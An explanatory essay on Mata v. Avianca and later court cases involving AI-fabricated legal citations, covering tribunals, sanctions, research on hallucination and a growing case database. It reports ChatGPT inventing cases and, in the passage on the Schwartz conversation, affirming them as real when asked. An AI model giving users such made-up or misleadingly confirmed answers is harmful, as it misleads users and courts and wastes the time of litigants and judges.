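Six months after *Mata*, a British tax tribunal dealt with fabricated cases cited by a litigant who had no lawyer. SCL's *False citations* calls *Harber v HMRC* the first reported UK decision to find that AI had invented a litigant's cases. According to Legal Futures' *Litigant unwittingly put fake cases generated by AI before tribunal*, the tax authority, HMRC, charged Felicity Harber a penalty of £3,265 for failing to notify it that she owed capital gains tax on a property she had sold. She appealed, arguing that her mental health, her ignorance of the law, or both gave her a reasonable excuse.

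Harber gave the tribunal summaries of nine earlier decisions, all won by the taxpayer. Five concerned mental health and four concerned ignorance of the law. She said that they came from "a friend in a solicitor's office". Neither HMRC nor the tribunal could find any of them, but two resembled real cases that the taxpayer had lost. "Baker", supposedly from 2020, was similar to a 2018 case about a taxpayer with depression, and "David Perrin" shared a surname with Christine Perrin, whose case is the main authority on reasonable excuse.

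When the tribunal asked Harber whether she had used a system like ChatGPT, she said it was "possible" but that she could not see what difference it made. Judge Anne Redston and her colleague Helen Myerscough found that AI had generated the cases and accepted that Harber had not known this. Six of the summaries used the American spelling "favor", and identical phrases recurred. All but one concerned late filing, but HMRC had penalized her for something else.

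Harber was partly right that the fake cases made no difference. The tribunal acknowledged that invented cases matter less in appeals like hers, where the law is well settled and the result depends on the taxpayer's own circumstances. It rejected her appeal because her condition would not have stopped a reasonable person from contacting HMRC, and because her ignorance of the law was not reasonable. But it held that fake cases do harm even when they do not change the result. They waste public money and the time of the tribunal and HMRC, and they delay other people's appeals. These are largely Castel's first two harms, with more emphasis on the people whose appeals are delayed. The tribunal also quoted him on cynicism.

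Later tax tribunals have also been fairly lenient toward people without lawyers. ICAEW's *Use of AI criticised in tax case* reported that in *Gunnarsson*, a 2025 case, a higher tribunal did not consider the taxpayer "highly culpable" because he had no legal training, though it warned that it might impose sanctions in future. In January 2026, Allatt (2026), in *Gary Elden v The Commissioners for HMRC*, refused HMRC's request to throw out the appeal of a man who represented himself, even though he had used AI inaccurately. Affable, by contrast, lost its case because of its lawyer's misuse of AI.

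### Cynicism and doubts about real rulings

Castel's claim about cynicism is plausible but unproven. The evidence for it is mostly that other judges agree with it. The tribunal in *Harber* repeated it, and the judge in the Massachusetts insurance case questioned "our collective character", according to Law360. These remarks show that judges are worried, but they do not measure public opinion. Even a fall in public trust would be hard to attribute to fake citations, since people lose faith in courts for many other reasons.

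Harber herself asked how the tribunal could be confident that HMRC's cases were genuine. Her question resembles Castel's last harm, in which a litigant defies a ruling by "disingenuously claiming doubt about its authenticity". But Harber was not defying a ruling, and nothing suggests that her question was insincere. She had just learned that nine plausible cases were fake, so it was reasonable to wonder about the others.

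The tribunal could answer Harber easily. HMRC had supplied the full text of each judgment, and anyone could read them on free public websites, which she had not known about. This answer is good because it does not depend on how a decision reads. Macfarlanes' *Fake cases and real consequences* points out that it was hard to prove Harber's cases were fake, and calls Castel's remarks on the flaws of the "Varghese" text a "vague yardstick", because real judges sometimes write and reason badly too.

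Cases are harder to look up when courts do not publish their rulings for free. Schwartz told Castel he had thought one missing case might be unpublished or hard to access. Feldman complained that not everyone can use Westlaw or LexisNexis. Failla agreed, but the case Feldman had meant to cite was published, and other briefs in the lawsuit had already cited it correctly. Free access to rulings would give people less reason to doubt that a ruling is real and make it harder to pretend to doubt it. None of the litigants described here defied a ruling by pretending to doubt its authenticity, so the last harm Castel listed remains a prediction.

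### Rulings that relied on fabricated authority

Castel's list leaves out the most direct harm, that a court believes a fabricated decision and relies on it to decide a case. This did not happen in *Mata* because Avianca's lawyers and Castel both looked for the cited cases.

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia trial court cited two cases that do not exist when it refused to reopen a divorce (Watkins, 2025). The wife, Nimat Shahid, had argued that her husband relied on a published notice and so had not properly notified her of the divorce case. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, noted that a lawyer had apparently drafted the order for the judge to sign, a common practice in many state courts. Shahid pointed out the fake cases on appeal, and the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and penalized the husband's lawyer.

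Above the Law, a legal news site, observed that until then opponents and careful judges had kept catching fakes before they did real harm, but this was true only of the fakes anyone knew about. An unnoticed fake leads to no sanctions order or news report, so earlier rulings may have relied on fabricated authority without anyone finding out. Shahid had the means to appeal and someone who checked the citations, but a person without either would have lost.

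In the second Georgia case, a prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, submitted a brief that cited nonexistent cases and real ones that did not match her arguments. The trial court used the brief to deny a new trial to Hannah Payne, who had been convicted of murder. According to Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026), the Georgia Supreme Court threw out that denial, sent the case back, and suspended Leslie from practicing before it for six months. Payne's conviction stands for now, but she had to go to the state's highest court to get her request considered without the fake cases.

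In both cases the trial judge could have found the problem by looking up the citations, as Castel did, but Rule 11 does not require judges to do so. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* notes that AI errors have also involved judges and their clerks. Once a fake case appears in a real ruling, it becomes harder to detect, because a lawyer who searches for its name may find a real court citing it. Only someone who then tries to read the cited case will discover that it does not exist.

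## How the opinion became a standard example of AI hallucination

*Mata v. Avianca* was well known before Castel issued his opinion. The New York Times covered the fake cases on May 27, 2023, two days after Schwartz admitted using ChatGPT and almost four weeks before the opinion. Ars Technica covered them on May 30, according to the articles cited in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI errors. The Ars Technica headline quoted the word "unprecedented" from Castel's May 4 order, as did the law firm Hinshaw's May 31 alert, *New York Lawyer Who Cited Non-Existent Cases Generated by ChatGPT* (2023).

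The hearing on June 8 brought more coverage. The New York Times published another article that day, and Inner City Press posted live updates on Twitter, as its reporter Lee (2023) recalled in *$5000 Fine for Lawyers Using ChatGPT to Sue Avianca*. In his June 22 opinion, Castel referred to the "significant publicity" that the lawyers' actions had generated.

### Courts and bar associations

Courts repeat a line from page 24 of the opinion: "A fake opinion is not 'existing law'." Judges can use it to explain briefly why an invented case is not an ordinary legal mistake. The Second Circuit quoted Castel on this point in *Park v. Kim*, seven months after his ruling. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) wrote that appeals courts have started quoting the line to lawyers, and linked to a report on a Sixth Circuit decision that sanctioned two of them. She wrote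 the article for Free Law Project, a nonprofit that runs a free database of court records. She also used *Mata* to introduce the fake citation as AI's best-known legal mistake. The federal trial courts in Connecticut and New Hampshire have posted *Mata v. Avianca* on their websites.

Lawyers who write for other lawyers often prefer to cite the opinion's opening page. The law firm Reed Smith, for example, stressed Castel's sentence about lawyers' "gatekeeping role" and his remark that using a reliable AI tool is not improper. Together they give practicing lawyers usable advice.

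Bar associations give similar advice, though it is hard to show that they got it from Castel. In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512, its first formal ethics opinion on generative AI. The opinion applies existing professional rules to lawyers' use of the technology and treats citations to nonexistent decisions as a general problem. The ABA drew on the D.C. Bar's *Ethics Opinion 388*, which begins by saying that technology has not changed lawyers' "fundamental ethical obligations". Mondaq's *New ABA Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* presents *Mata* as the background to the ABA's opinion. That is plausible, but by mid-2024 the ABA had other incidents to respond to, including *Park v. Kim*.

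Chief Justice John Roberts also described the problem without naming the case. In his annual report of December 31, 2023, he wrote that an AI application "made headlines this year" because lawyers using it had cited nonexistent cases in their briefs. "Always a bad idea," he added, in a passage Butterick quotes in *Roberts on AI and the judiciary*. *Mata* fits the description, but Fortune (2024) connected the report to newer fake citations, in a case involving Donald Trump's former lawyer Michael Cohen, which had come to light a few days earlier. The remark was a small part of the report. Roberts was mainly interested in how AI would change the work of the courts, and he expected it to affect trial judges significantly, according to Howe, in *AI won't displace human judges, but will affect judiciary*.

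### AI researchers

Researchers who study language models tend to cite the invented cases and leave out the judge's reasoning. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) mentions the $5,000 fine in its first paragraph, citing a press report, and then proves that some hallucination follows from statistics alone. The theorem covers calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often things occur, and arbitrary facts, which a model cannot work out from other facts. For such facts, the hallucination rate is at least close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, even if the data contain no errors.

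*Mata* fits this theorem poorly. Kalai and Vempala point out that references to books and articles usually appear more than once, so there is no statistical reason why a model must invent them. The same is presumably true of published appeals court decisions, which later courts cite repeatedly.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, list the "fabrication of legal precedents" among the problems that motivate their work. They cite the New York Times article of June 8, published two weeks before the opinion. Their method detects "confabulations", their term for wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that the model may answer differently if asked again. It puts the same question to a model several times, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates entropy, a measure of how much the meanings vary. Entropy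 is zero if all the answers mean the same thing and highest if each means something different.

On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method averaged 0.790 at predicting which answers were wrong. A version that ignored meaning averaged 0.691. The tests covered subjects such as trivia, biology and mathematics, but not legal citations. The method might have flagged "Varghese" if ChatGPT had offered a different case each time, but it does not help when a model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

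Papers about law are more likely to cite the opinion itself, as *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* does. Others use Schwartz's conversation with ChatGPT. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) quotes his question "Is varghese a real case" and treats it as an attempt to verify the citation, though Schwartz later said he already suspected the answer.

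*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) examines what the software should have done in the same conversation. ChatGPT presented the cases without indicating that they were unverified, then failed to correct, qualify or withhold its answer when Schwartz asked whether they were real. The paper accepts that the lawyers were still responsible for checking. Castel did not consider what a chatbot's developer owes its users, because OpenAI was not a party to the lawsuit.

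### Why this case became the example

In *Being a Competent Lawyer in the Age of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, a student fellow called *Mata* the "archetypical example" of AI hallucination. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, lists several earlier cases in *AI Hallucination Cases*, his public database of court decisions about hallucinated material. On May 8, 2023, an Australian court dismissed the appeal of a man named Nash, who had no lawyer. It found that authorities he cited did not exist and said that a program such as ChatGPT had perhaps helped him. A ruling in Maine against another self-represented litigant came eight days before Castel's opinion, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025).

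*Mata* became famous partly because of its timing. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, so the story broke when the product was about six months old and many people were trying it for the first time. The first press reports came before the opinion, so the opinion cannot have caused the initial attention. But timing does not fully explain the fame, because the Australian and Maine rulings came within weeks of *Mata* and stayed obscure. Reporters may have been more interested in *Mata* because it involved experienced Manhattan lawyers, though this is a guess.

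There is better evidence that the chat record mattered, at least to later writers. Castel attached Schwartz's screenshots to the opinion, and researchers are still analyzing them three years later. The quotable writing has clearly helped too, since courts and law firms keep quoting it. But the line courts prefer to quote appears deep in the legal analysis, so a strong first page can explain only some of this. People may also quote the opinion because it is already famous.

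Anyone can see what is wrong with citing a case that does not exist, but it often takes a lawyer to recognize that a real case does not support an argument. This may have made *Mata* more memorable, though no one seems to have tested that. It would explain why Kalai and Vempala could tell the story in one sentence and Farquhar and colleagues in a phrase.

### Common misreadings of the ruling

In *Mata v. Avianca*, Castel based the sanctions on the lawyers' "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court." Some accounts suggest instead that he punished them for using AI. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), for example, says, "Their crime? They trusted ChatGPT." Castel also quoted several of Schwartz's prompts word for word, although the paper says the court proceeding did not explicitly discuss how the lawyers had prompted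 ChatGPT.

Ambrogi (2023) reported in *Court Imposes Sanctions on Lawyers Who Filed Bogus Cases* that, according to Castel, if the lawyers had confessed early, their actions might not have warranted sanctions. This is a reasonable inference, but Castel wrote only that the record would "look quite different".

The $5,000 fine was a single penalty for both lawyers and the firm, not an amount for each. Kalai and Vempala write that the lawyers believed the cases were correct. That may be true of Schwartz in March 2023, but Castel rejected the claim that Schwartz still believed this when he prepared the April affidavit.

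Schwartz used ChatGPT and LoDuca signed the filing, but short summaries often merge the two lawyers into one. Hinshaw's alert describes a single attorney who generated and cited the fake cases. Reed Smith's summary also refers to one attorney and says that he confessed when he faced a motion for sanctions. There was no such motion, because Castel had raised the issue himself.

The opinion is famous but not binding. When an appeals court in another part of the country quotes Castel, it does so because it agrees with him.

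### The growing number of cases

In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that the story would spread widely and "hopefully inoculate a lot of lawyers and other professionals" against similar mistakes. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive. By then, Charlotin's database held 116 cases from 12 countries, including 20 from that month.

The database has since become the usual measure of the problem. The Fifth Circuit has cited it by name, as Hicks noted, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) refers to it when discussing the scope of the problem. Willison, eDiscovery Today, Jones's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) and TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) are among the sources that recorded its total as it grew.

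| Date | Cases in Charlotin's database |
|---|---|
| May 25, 2025 | 116 |
| June 8, 2025 | 149 |
| July 16, 2025 | 212 |
| December 2025 | about 712 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 |
| June 4, 2026 | 1,545 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 |

The total grew almost nineteenfold in under 17 months, but the pace has leveled off. Charlotin added slightly fewer than two cases a day between late May and mid-July 2025. From December 2025 to October 2026, the rate stayed at about five a day. Fake citations may have stopped becoming more common, but the steady rate could also reflect how quickly courts write about them and how quickly Charlotin can find the decisions.

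The database includes only cases in which a court noticed the problem and discussed it more than briefly. Usually the court must have found, or at least implied, that someone relied on hallucinated material, but Charlotin also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. The Australian court, for instance, wrote only that Nash had "perhaps" used AI. The count therefore leaves out every fake that no one caught and may include a few that a person made up without AI.

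Hicks reported that most of the cases in the database involve people representing themselves, although Willison described it as a list of lawyers caught in the act. Still, more than 800 of the more than 2,000 decisions involve licensed lawyers, who had a professional duty to check.

AI use has grown as well. In a Law360 Pulse survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates, who are law students working at firms, said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If AI use is growing faster than the number of cases, the risk in any one filing may be falling even as the total rises. To find out, researchers would need to measure what share of a random sample of filings from each year cites fabricated authority.

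### Whether the warning worked

Castel expected less from the publicity than Willison did. A Rule 11 sanction should deter both the lawyers in the case and others who might do the same. Castel thought $5,000 was enough to do both, but he weighed the publicity only when considering whether Schwartz and LoDuca would repeat what they had done, which he thought unlikely. He did not predict that the publicity would deter anyone else.

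People who represent themselves may never hear about even a well-publicized sanction against lawyers, and those who do may still struggle to use AI safely. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that self-represented people may get more hallucinations than lawyers do, because they describe their problems in everyday language and a model may answer as if their mistaken ideas about the law were correct. Schwartz, a lawyer for about 30 years, made a similar mistake when he asked ChatGPT for cases to support a rule that Castel later rejected.

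Ignorance has become a less convincing excuse for lawyers. Feldman, the lawyer in *Flycatcher*, knew about *Mata* and still cited another nonexistent case. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* notes that prominent law firms were still filing hallucinations in April 2026. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) reports that in June a judge removed the lawyers on both sides of a case after finding that both had used AI to argue it. *Mata* may have taught many lawyers that ChatGPT invents cases, but that knowledge does not help a lawyer who is short of time or believes that a newer tool has solved the problem.

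Some judges now impose much heavier penalties, such as the nearly $39,000 that Law360 reported in October 2026. This suggests they no longer think a fine like Castel's is enough, but it is too early to say whether heavier penalties deter people any better. Charlotin kept adding about five cases a day to his database in the months after the *Flycatcher* client lost its case in February 2026, though some of those decisions concern filings from before then.

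The warning may also have been too narrow. In September 2026 New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer who had used ChatGPT in an appeal against a murder conviction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. ChatGPT had invented police testimony. A lawyer who had learned from *Mata* to look up every case could still have missed it, because catching invented testimony requires comparing the filing with the trial record.
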